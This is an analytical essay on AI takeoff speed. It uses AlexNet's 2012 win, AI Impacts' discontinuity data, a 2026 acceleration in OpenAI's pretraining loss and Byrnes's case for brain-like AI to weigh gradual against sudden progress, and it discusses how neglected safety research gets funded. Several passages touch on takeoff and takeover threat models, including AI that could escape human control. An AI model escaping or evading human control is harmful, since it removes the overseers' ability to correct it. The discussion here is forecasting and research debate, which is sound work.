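In an exchange with the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy, Christiano explained why he expects people to have warning of even new methods. A new method usually starts out worse than the old one and takes work to catch up. In a large field, people notice it early and invest heavily before it overtakes, so an observer can plot the two methods as continuous curves and estimate when they will cross. Christiano counted deep learning among his examples, along with solar power and early cars. He allowed that in a small field nobody may pay attention until the new method is ahead, and that a large private project may go a long time without publishing, so that its steady improvement looks like a leap to outsiders.

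Several groups of people could have seen neural networks overtake older methods before AlexNet won:

| Who could have seen it | Data | Neural network compared with older method | Time before AlexNet's win |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun and his audience at a 2007 workshop | objects on cluttered backgrounds, one camera | 20.8% errors against 43.3% | nearly 5 years |
| Speech researchers | single speech sounds | 23.0% errors against 24.4% | nearly 3 years |
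| Speech researchers | telephone calls | 18.5% errors against 27.4% | 14 months |
| Entrants in the traffic-sign contest | traffic signs | 0.54% errors against 3.86% | 14 months |
| Readers of Google's paper on its cat-detecting network | ImageNet pictures in about 10,000 categories | 19.2% right against 16.7% | 4 months |
| The Toronto team | its own training runs on ImageNet | gradual improvement, in private | up to a year |
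| People who followed only the ImageNet contest | winning scores of 2010 and 2011 | no neural network to compare | none |

There was plenty of warning, but the public results didn't show neural networks gradually catching up with other methods. In every public result in the table, the neural network was already ahead. Nobody could have plotted a convolutional network catching up with hand-designed features on the contest's photographs, because there is no known score for one before 2012. The network overtook those features privately, on the computer in Krizhevsky's bedroom.

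Speech recognition results showed neural networks overtaking the older method as the networks got deeper, but did not show them gaining on it year by year. On telephone calls, a network with a single layer between input and output did worse than the older method, while a seven-layer network that also used more of the surrounding sound did much better. Someone looking for an early sign in 2011 would have learned more from comparing small networks with large ones than from comparing successive years' winners.

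Both of Christiano's exceptions apply at least roughly to 2012, because the ImageNet contest was a small field, with only six teams that year, and the Toronto team worked in private. His view allowed for a surprise in a case like this, so the result doesn't count against it but doesn't support it much either. Kosoy illustrated this problem by imagining that a small group reached very powerful AI with a new technique, and that a defender of Christiano explained afterwards that AI was a crowded field but that particular technique was not. One could say the same of 2012, when many people worked on computer vision but very few trained large convolutional networks on photographs.

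Christiano cared more about a later point, when deep learning overtakes human workers and ordinary software at valuable tasks. At the time of the exchange, he called deep learning useless for virtually all tasks but expected it to become the better option for a huge range of them relatively soon. His account fits the evidence better here, because companies were investing hundreds of billions of dollars a year in AI while economists were still struggling to find its effect in productivity statistics.

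### A change of slope

Kosoy answered Christiano by dividing progress into new ideas and improvements to existing ones. She argued that the first version of a new idea is often only slightly better than the best existing technology, because making an idea work takes a lot of detailed effort. A new idea may therefore change the rate of progress without causing a large jump. If so, people can extrapolate a trend until the next new idea arrives, but not beyond it. Kosoy's example of such a change was the start of the deep learning revolution.

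AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) describes a similar change of slope in physics. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but only when they are very cold. For decades, researchers raised the highest working temperature by about 0.4 degrees a year. In 1986 they discovered a new family of ceramic superconductors, the first of which put the record 26 years ahead of its trend. Another ceramic from the family made the record jump 140 years ahead of trend in 1987, and the rate of progress rose to 5.7 degrees a year.

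Image recognition fits Kosoy's account better than Christiano's. Extending the 2010–2011 trend on a logarithmic scale would have given a predicted error rate 1.4 times the actual rate in 2012 and almost seven times the actual rate in 2017. But Kosoy's description of new ideas as beginning with a slight improvement fits the 2009 speech result better than the 2012 contest, because AlexNet's first result was much more than a slight improvement.

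Another participant in the exchange doubted that new ideas usually change the slope of a trend, and suggested that they may simply keep it going. On this view, Moore's law is a series of separate techniques for shrinking transistors, each replacing the last as it runs out. Speech recognition somewhat fits this pattern. Its error rate in 2015 was about where the trend of the early 2000s would have put it, so deep learning may have restored the earlier trend before improving on it. Deep learning reached image recognition within a couple of years of reaching speech recognition, but it seems to have sped up progress sharply there, while in speech it mostly continued the existing trend.

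Christiano thought Kosoy's picture was broadly compatible with his own. He thought AI was reasonably likely to look quite different in 20 years, but unlikely to within five. Kosoy agreed that the next year should be fairly predictable but thought the next decade was not. They also disagreed about how much warning people would get while a new idea turned into a product. Kosoy pointed out that AI might not need to become a product to be dangerous, and that software becomes a product quickly anyway. After AlexNet, neural networks took only months to reach photo search, whereas those for speech had taken about three years to reach phones.

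### How common are large jumps?

AI Impacts looked for an answer in the history of other technologies. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) summarises the group's study of 37 trends, or 38 by the summary's own count. The group found ten events that each clearly departed from the previous trend and were worth more than a century of earlier progress: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship Great Eastern, the first two working telegraph cables across the Atlantic, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun of the First World War, nuclear weapons, the first intercontinental missile and the superconductor of 1987. AlexNet was worth three to six years of earlier progress, far below that threshold. Chess, the only other AI trend in the study, had no jump of even ten years.

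How rare such jumps seem depends on what one counts:

| Measure | Large, clear jumps |
|---|---|
| Trends with at least one | 32% |
| Average number per trend per year | 0.001 |
| Share of new records in a trend | 1.4% |
| Share of all progress that came from them | 14% |

At a rate of 0.001 a year, a trend has about a 1% chance of a large jump in any given decade. That figure applies to whether AI will jump ahead in the next ten years. The 14% figure is more relevant to whether a particular level of ability will arrive as part of a jump, because a trend makes so much progress during one.

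AI Impacts chose its trends by searching for likely jumps, asking the public for suggestions and then picking measures for which it could find data, so Grace treats the results as an upper limit on how common jumps are in general. The yearly rate of jumps could still be too low for modern technology, because it averages over many centuries with few records and most of the jumps came after 1800.

A threshold of a hundred years of progress is also too high for questions about AI. AlexNet's lead was roughly four years of progress on a logarithmic scale, and four years of progress separate the first version of ChatGPT from the models of late 2026. If one laboratory made that much progress in a single step, governments and rivals would have little time to react, but AI Impacts would not count it as even a moderate discontinuity.

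The survey also gives Kosoy some support. Fifteen of the trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them, a change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, people who see a jump should expect faster progress to follow, as it did after AlexNet.

Carl Shulman, who also writes about AI risk, took a middle position in a discussion among Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky. He argued that a milestone is disproportionately likely to fall in a period when technology is unusually favourable, and gave AlexNet and the move of neural networks to GPUs as his example, but he still expected most milestones to arrive outside such periods. He expected wild acceleration once AI began improving AI, but he objected to assuming that a rare leap in algorithms would happen at the same moment, which he described as a separate, additional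 miracle.

The ImageNet scores illustrate Shulman's point. The winning error rate fell in seven yearly steps between 2010 and 2017. The 2012 step made up 14% of that time but 36% of the fall in percentage points, or 18% on a logarithmic scale. An error rate chosen at random from that range would therefore have been more likely to be reached in 2012 than in an average year, but would still probably have been reached in some other year. The 2012 winner happened to be the first to beat the error rate of a typical person, which was 19% in AI Impacts' small sample.

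### Precursors and thresholds

Yudkowsky thinks forerunners prove very little, because people can always find some afterwards. He notes that about an hour before the first nuclear reactor started its chain reaction, there was a reactor almost ready to do so. He guarantees that even after the most sudden AI takeoff, someone could look back and point to earlier systems that foreshadowed it.

Any account of 2012 that lists the speech results and the Swiss group's wins as early signs is open to the charge of hindsight, since historians know to look for them only because AlexNet won. The fairest check is who acted on the signs beforehand. In 2009 the group in Bonn announced plans for an experiment much like AlexNet, and in 2011 Sutskever persuaded Krizhevsky to try ImageNet. So some people read the signs correctly in advance, but the other five teams in the 2012 contest either missed them or chose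 not to act on them.

Yudkowsky also rejects the idea that a system with 95% of the technology should have at least 10% of the impact. He argues that chimpanzees have nearly the same brains as people but have got nowhere near a tenth of the way to the Moon. He also asks which earlier company had 95% of Amazon's ideas and a tenth of its value. His example from AI is again AlphaGo. Christiano replies that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas companies will try to make every version of their AI useful.

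AlexNet's scores support Christiano's view. The Toronto team measured four changes to its network, and leaving out any one of them would have reduced its 8.7-point lead by at most 1.3 points, so it would still have won easily. But the team did not report a score without dropout, which may have mattered much more than the other ingredients.

Vision researchers' reaction supports Yudkowsky's view, because it had a threshold even if the technology improved gradually. The Swiss group's wins had almost no effect on mainstream computer vision, but nearly everyone switched to deep learning soon after AlexNet's win.

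Some technologies have a physical threshold too. Ocean liners had been getting gradually faster for about eighty years when John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across the Atlantic in 1919, at around four times the record speed for a ship. AI Impacts estimates that this jump equaled about 350 years of progress. Planes had been improving steadily since 1903, but they couldn't compete for the record until they could fly the roughly 1,600 miles without stopping. Grace's account suggests that anyone who had plotted the speed and range of planes could have predicted the jump.

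For neural networks, the equivalent of an aircraft's range was the size of network that researchers could practically train, which GPUs had already increased greatly by 2009. But while everyone knew the distance from Newfoundland to Ireland, nobody knew how large a network had to be to beat hand-designed features on photographs. Forecasters of advanced AI have the same problem. They can follow computing power and test scores closely without knowing what level would let an AI do most jobs or escape human control.

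### What would separate the two views?

The recent history of AI looked normal to both Yudkowsky and Christiano, so neither could easily name a past event that the other had failed to expect. Ajeya Cotra, who took part in the discussion with Shulman and now works at METR, proposed that they instead bet on how many of a chosen set of performance measures would break upwards from their trends within two or three years. Yudkowsky agreed in principle that their disagreement should show up in such breaks. But he thought they would struggle to define a break, and that both would look up the same past trends and make much the same forecast. He also expected standard tests to stay on trend, because researchers work to improve scores on them. He thought people's sense of a program's intelligence would be more revealing, but harder to bet on.

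In Sarah Constantin's comparison of seven fields, deep learning brought clear jumps in two, images and speech, around 2012. A gradualist could consider two a low count, while Yudkowsky could emphasize that a single method broke both trends. They would have had to agree in advance on how many jumps would count as sudden progress.

Two breaks like those of 2012 would not settle the argument, because few teams were competing then and there were signs in neighbouring fields. A new method would be much stronger evidence for Yudkowsky if it suddenly took a large lead at something many well-funded companies were already competing to improve, such as the cost of writing software. There would also have to have been no weaker version closing the gap, even inside the company that made it. Christiano has said that such cases would surprise him and are a minority of progress. Several years of rapid economic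 growth driven by AI, with people still in control, would be strong evidence for Christiano.

The economic test may come too late to help. Daniel Kokotajlo argued that forecasts of powerful AI within a few years are hard to reconcile with a slow takeoff, because the economy wouldn't have time to double first. He put the chance of a fast takeoff at about 70%. Christiano agreed that if very powerful AI came within ten years, the takeoff would be faster than he otherwise expected, perhaps taking about a year. Some forecasters now expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027, which would leave hardly any time for a four-year doubling.

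### Pretraining loss in 2026

OpenAI's own models now offer a live test of whether a trend has changed slope. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the company's record of pretraining loss and argued that laboratories should use such figures in shared safety standards. Pretraining is the stage in which a language model learns to predict text, before further training teaches it to solve problems and follow instructions. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate the loss, also called log-perplexity. For each token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, one looks up the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and then averages the negative logarithms:

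L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. OpenAI measured the loss on text from its own codebase that it had kept out of training.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the loss figures for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or seven times as fast. The typical probability that a model gave to the correct token rose by about 2% a year at the old rate, and it rises by 17% a year at the new one. The multiple depends on how one draws the lines, and the Swedish news site Techkoll reports a range of four to ten times in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

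AI Impacts' method allows a rough comparison with AlexNet, though neither AI Impacts nor METR made this calculation. In the nine months to November, the fitted line fell by 0.117, which would have taken 5.3 years at the old rate. That put OpenAI about four and a half years ahead of its old trend, or about two years ahead if the new rate was four times the old one and seven if it was ten times. AlexNet was three to six years ahead.

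Both estimates depend on a slow period just before the jump. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then fell quickly from GPT-5.3 onwards. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the commenter gw suggests a mundane explanation, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and, when it solved the problem, benefited from two years of research and unused computing power all at once. If that is right, the fair baseline is the average pace over the whole period since GPT-4, which is about 0.05 a year based on METR's fitted lines. The recent pace is only about three times that, and it should slow once OpenAI has caught up.

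There are also doubts about the measure. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI admits that it tested the models on a small amount of text. Techkoll reports that two broad indices of model capabilities, one from Epoch AI and one from METR, show no matching break in 2026. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long stretches of their own output, and that doing this better can raise test scores while the loss stays about the same. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to OpenAI's. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than in OpenAI's curve. Kaplan pointed out that the loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code.

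Progress on AI tests had already sped up once, when companies introduced models that reason at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found this speedup in three of the four measures it examined. The exception was a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions unlike those of the tasks companies had been training them on. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist argues that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024 and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If so, a single method reached the two companies at different times, much as deep learning had reached speech before images, and counting two separate accelerations would overestimate how fast AI was speeding up.

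The next few models should help show whether gw's explanation is right or the change is lasting. It took until 2014, two years after AlexNet, for ImageNet's winners to gain more from the faster trend than from the jump itself. If OpenAI's loss keeps falling by about 0.15 a year through 2027, catching up on two years of delayed work will no longer explain the decline, because that work will have been used up long before. Outsiders can check this only if OpenAI keeps publishing the figures. The bend in the curve dates from February 2026, but the public first saw it in late November.

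## Does 2012 show that neglected approaches can suddenly win?

The 2012 breakthrough shows that a neglected approach can win within a few years of its first clear successes. It provides very little evidence of how often that happens, because people remember the approach that won and forget the others. It is also a weak precedent for the most alarming version of the argument, in which an obscure method reaches superhuman ability in two years or less. Neural networks were unpopular in 2008, but banks had been using them for over a decade, and turning them into today's AI took many more years and enormous spending after AlexNet.

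The argument is roughly that what happened with neural networks could happen again. A few researchers kept working on them after most specialists had given up, and between 2009 and 2014 the networks replaced the standard methods in speech and image recognition. Large language models are now the standard approach, and a few researchers somewhere are working on a method that most specialists ignore. If that method overtook language models just as quickly, much of today's safety research and regulation would apply to the wrong kind of AI, and there would be little time to start again.

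### How neglected were neural networks?

Neural networks attracted few researchers and little money in computer vision, but they were doing better elsewhere. Their best-known backer in the 2000s was the Canadian research institute CIFAR. Sandusky (2024), in *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*, says that Hinton joined the institute's first programme in 1987 and that a Canadian government research council also supported his work. In 2004 Hinton, Bengio and others persuaded CIFAR to start a new programme, which Hinton led for ten years. LeCun and Ng were early members. Sandusky doesn't say how much funding there was, but the community was clearly small, since the programme's first summer school, in 2005, had 28 participants. More than 2,700 people have now attended.

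Sandusky was writing for the institute, which has an interest in being seen to have spotted the winner early. Even so, Hinton's group had public support for most of the period when neural networks were supposedly abandoned.

Neural networks also had commercial uses. Cade Metz, quoted in Understanding AI, writes that LeCun's system at one point read more than 10% of all cheques deposited in the United States. Cardon, Cointet and Mazières found more publications on neural networks than on symbolic AI, though many of these came out after 2012.

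How suddenly neural networks won depends on when one starts counting. AlexNet came three years after the first speech record, eight years after the start of the CIFAR programme and 26 years after Hinton and his colleagues popularised backpropagation. For most of that time, chips were too slow and there were too few images for the method to succeed. Someone looking for the next neglected approach to succeed should therefore ask what each candidate lacks and whether that is about to become readily available.

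### The approaches that did not win

Many other unpopular approaches had stubborn supporters in the same years. Douglas Lenat had been working since 1984 on Cyc, a huge collection of common-sense facts and rules entered by hand. Jeff Hawkins, who had designed the PalmPilot, co-founded the company Numenta in 2005 to build software modelled on the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Ben Goertzel, who helped run the 2009 survey of AGI researchers, started OpenCog in 2008 to combine several kinds of AI in one system. None of these projects displaced the mainstream. If one had, people would now tell a very similar story about its founder.

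Suppose there were 50 neglected approaches in 2005 and exactly one of them won. The obvious estimate is that such an approach has a 2% chance, but that estimate is very uncertain. If each approach independently has a chance p of winning, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰

| Chance for each approach | Chance that exactly one of 50 wins | Chance that at least one wins |
|---|---|---|
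| 0.5% | 20% | 22% |
| 1% | 31% | 39% |
| 2% | 37% | 64% |
| 5% | 20% | 92% |

With 50 approaches, exactly one winner is about as likely if each has a 0.5% chance of success as if each has a 5% chance, so we can't tell from one success which is closer to the truth. The number 50 is also invented, and with 500 approaches and one winner, the estimated chance for each would be 0.2%.

The last column matters because even if any particular neglected approach will probably fail, it may be quite likely that at least one succeeds. Selection bias is therefore a good reply to someone who defends a favourite idea by saying "they laughed at Hinton too", but a much weaker reply to someone who only says that the next big method might come from somewhere unexpected.

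The odds also depend on what an approach has already achieved. Before 2012, neural networks had a commercial product, and LeCun had shown them beating support vector machines by a wide margin on cluttered images. If only five of the 50 approaches had a similar record, each of those five had about a one in five chance of being the winner, rather than one in 50. Stubborn supporters are a weaker sign, since Lenat, Hawkins and Goertzel were stubborn too.

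It can also be hard to tell when an approach has failed. In 2005, neural networks for photographs looked like a failure. Unsupervised pre-training, which many in Hinton's circle considered essential, turned out to be unnecessary for AlexNet. But a related method later returned in today's language models, which do most of their learning from unlabelled text.

### Byrnes's case for a new kind of AI

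Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, made the most detailed recent case that obscure research could produce a far more powerful AI. In 2025 he argued that language models would never reach superhuman ability in all areas. He expects a different kind of learning program, closer to the one in the human brain, to reach it, probably in 5 to 25 years. He points out that all of deep learning was a backwater as recently as 2012.

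Byrnes's main evidence is the brain. He regards the cortex as a single learning method repeated about 100 million times with small variations. The instructions for building it and the rest of the body have to fit into roughly 25,000 genes. Yet people invented farming, computers and rockets without any change to that design. He infers that there is a fairly simple method of learning that nobody has yet written down.

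He guesses that training such an AI to human level would take about a thousandth of the computation used to train the leading language models of 2022, perhaps little enough for one gaming graphics card. (A thousandth of GPT-4's training computation is still about 40,000 times AlexNet's.) If so, tens of thousands of groups could do it. He estimates that going from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research, and at most about two years of calendar time.

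He thinks there would be little warning, partly because language models are so good. A new method gets little attention or money until it can do something they can't, which becomes harder as they improve.

One objection is that if such a method existed, someone would have found it by now. Byrnes concedes that hugely profitable technologies rarely appear many years after they become possible, but he lists a few that did, including wheeled suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. He also mentions the theory of cause and effect, which confused scientists for decades before Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework for it. His best reply is again the cortex, which works even though nobody can explain how.

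One skeptical reader thought the brain would turn out to be messier than a language model, which would undermine the idea of a simple core. Another noted that neuroscience is an old field and saw no reason to expect the answer in the next decade. A third offered falling computing costs as a reason. A training run using about as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime cost roughly $200,000 at the time and might cost $30,000 five years later, so many more people would be able to experiment at that scale. This is the part of Byrnes's case that most resembles 2012, when cheap gaming cards let two students try what had been impractical.

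In other ways 2012 is a poor precedent for what Byrnes expects. By his own description, simulations based on theories of the cortex are unimpressive toys with no practical use, whereas neural networks were reading cheques long before they won. And going from AlexNet to today's AI took much more than 30 person-years. Byrnes answers that language models became useful early by imitating human writing, but then have trouble going beyond it. A brain-like AI would have to work everything out for itself, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did, so reaching human level would be hard but passing it would take little extra work. If he is right, AlphaZero is the precedent for the dangerous stage, and 2012 shows only that an unpopular method can catch up.

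His low opinion of language models looks doubtful. He expected them to remain research aids, like search engines and programming tools. METR estimates that Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace, mostly with help from AI, which suggests that language models are already more than that.

### What happened to the Riemann example

Byrnes also cited the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Nobody had proved it, even though a proof would bring a million-dollar prize and lasting fame. He argued that a valuable problem can stay unsolved for a long time, and that the solution may look simple once someone finds it.

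On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several separately written checkers had accepted it.

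The example still works as history, because the hypothesis was one of the most valued problems in mathematics and took 167 years to prove. But Byrnes had imagined an opponent objecting that it would surely have been proved if companies had put billions of dollars into it, as they had into AI. He answered that this was possible but not certain. Companies did not spend billions on the hypothesis, but they spent far more than that on AI in general, and one of their models helped prove it the year after he wrote, which favours his opponent. The proof also came from the mainstream, with a language model that Byrnes considers the wrong kind of AI.

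In August, Anthropic had already described a smaller result about the Riemann zeta function, the formula at the centre of the problem. Claude found it after someone asked for a proof of the whole Riemann hypothesis.

It is less clear whether the proof is simple in hindsight. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, cut the proof to about 76,000 lines within five days, making it more than 200 times shorter. They also made a more readable version of about 300,000 lines. Rubinstein's guide for human readers ran to 265 pages on 22 November and still left thirteen steps unproved. Most of the original length was evidently unnecessary, but the argument does not yet seem simple. Alpöge says it descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov used on an easier version of the problem, so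 an older idea was part of the answer, as in 2012.

If AI can settle a question that mathematicians couldn't answer for more than 150 years, it can probably also help search for better ways to build AI. That makes Byrnes's undiscovered learning method, if it exists, more likely to be found soon, but also more likely to be found by a large company, since large companies have the best models and can run the most copies. Byrnes doubts that language models will find it, but says he isn't sure that matters, because he is worried about what comes afterwards.

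### Christiano on the size of the field

Paul Christiano thinks an approach with few people behind it rarely overtakes the best existing technology at something people care a lot about. Small groups can still make sudden advances, but the advances they can make shrink relative to everyone else's work. The field has grown since AlexNet, with corporate investment in AI about 40 times as high in 2025 as in 2013, and the largest training runs have grown by a far larger factor.

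Google paid $44 million for Hinton's company, about 0.3% of corporate investment in AI in 2013. The same share in 2025 would have been about $1.8 billion, and a start-up worth that much is hard to overlook.

Byrnes can reply that most of the growth went to one approach. He estimates that more than 95% of the people working on AI safety and governance assume that language models will lead smoothly to superintelligence. A large field can still have few people working on a particular approach, as in image recognition in 2012, when only one of the six ImageNet teams used a deep network. But even a small share of a large field is a lot. Nobody seems to know what share of the investment in 2025 went to other methods, but if it was 2.5%, they received as much as all of AI did in 2013.

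The disagreement is mostly about how much work separates the first promising result from a very powerful AI. If it takes thousands of person-years, other companies will notice and join in, and the original group won't stay small or far ahead. Christiano's example of a private project that could still surprise outsiders involves 20 person-years of work, and he thinks even those surprises are becoming less common. But Byrnes estimates that all the remaining work would take about that long. So the growth of the field is reassuring only if his estimate is too low. AlexNet can't settle this, because two students won one contest after about a year of work but left most of the problem of vision unsolved.

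### Neglected ideas in AI safety

The same argument can be a reason to fund unpopular research. AE Studio, an American software consultancy, made this case in *The 'Neglected Approaches' Approach*, a 2023 plan for work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The company argued that researchers had explored only a small part of the possible ideas. If the popular ideas are only the best of those explored so far, developing them further may not produce anything much better, so it makes sense to try many others.

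AE Studio listed ten candidate approaches. One was to work out how the brain produces empathy and build something similar into AI. Another was to use advanced AI to develop better brain implants that would make human safety researchers more capable. It also offered small prizes for other people's ideas. An outside summary, *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, estimates that the effort has about 15 full-time staff.

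Selection bias is less of a problem for AE Studio's bet on many ideas than for a bet on one, because the company does not need to know which idea will work. If each of 50 ideas had an independent 2% chance of working, there would be a 64% chance that at least one did. But AE Studio also wrote that breakthroughs often come from ideas that look far-fetched until they succeed, which again considers only the successes. Most far-fetched ideas are neglected because people looked at them and saw problems. The case for funding them has to be that popular ideas already have enough people, so another researcher would add more elsewhere.

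*Assessment of AI safety agendas*, a reply to the plan, raises a more serious objection. Funders often favour problems that are large, solvable and neglected, but in AI safety they also need to ask whether success might make things worse. A failed image-recognition method wasted some students' time, whereas a safety project can speed up the development of dangerous AI. The reply recommends backing many approaches while limiting the harm each could do.

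This applies to AE Studio's own approach. AE Studio now argues that alignment will survive in AI systems that keep learning only if it also makes them more capable, since further improvement would otherwise remove it. Companies would gladly adopt such methods, which is an advantage. But a method that makes AI both safer and more capable also brings powerful AI closer, and its inventors may easily overrate its safety benefits. Byrnes complains that nearly everyone he knows of who is working on the most dangerous new kinds of AI already describes the work in terms of safety.

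Alignment research also lacks anything like the ImageNet challenge, a test that even the sceptics trusted. Without a comparable test of whether a very capable AI will remain safe, a good neglected idea could go unrecognised, and a bad one could keep its supporters for years. AE Studio itself suggested that building such tests might be especially valuable.

Better tests would matter even more if AI explored the ideas. One reader of the 2023 plan proposed using language models to generate and try out neglected safety ideas automatically. OpenAI's mathematics model worked through thousands of problems, so a similar effort in safety could cover far more than 50 ideas. But a computer can check whether a mathematical proof is correct, and safety research has no equally reliable test for its ideas.
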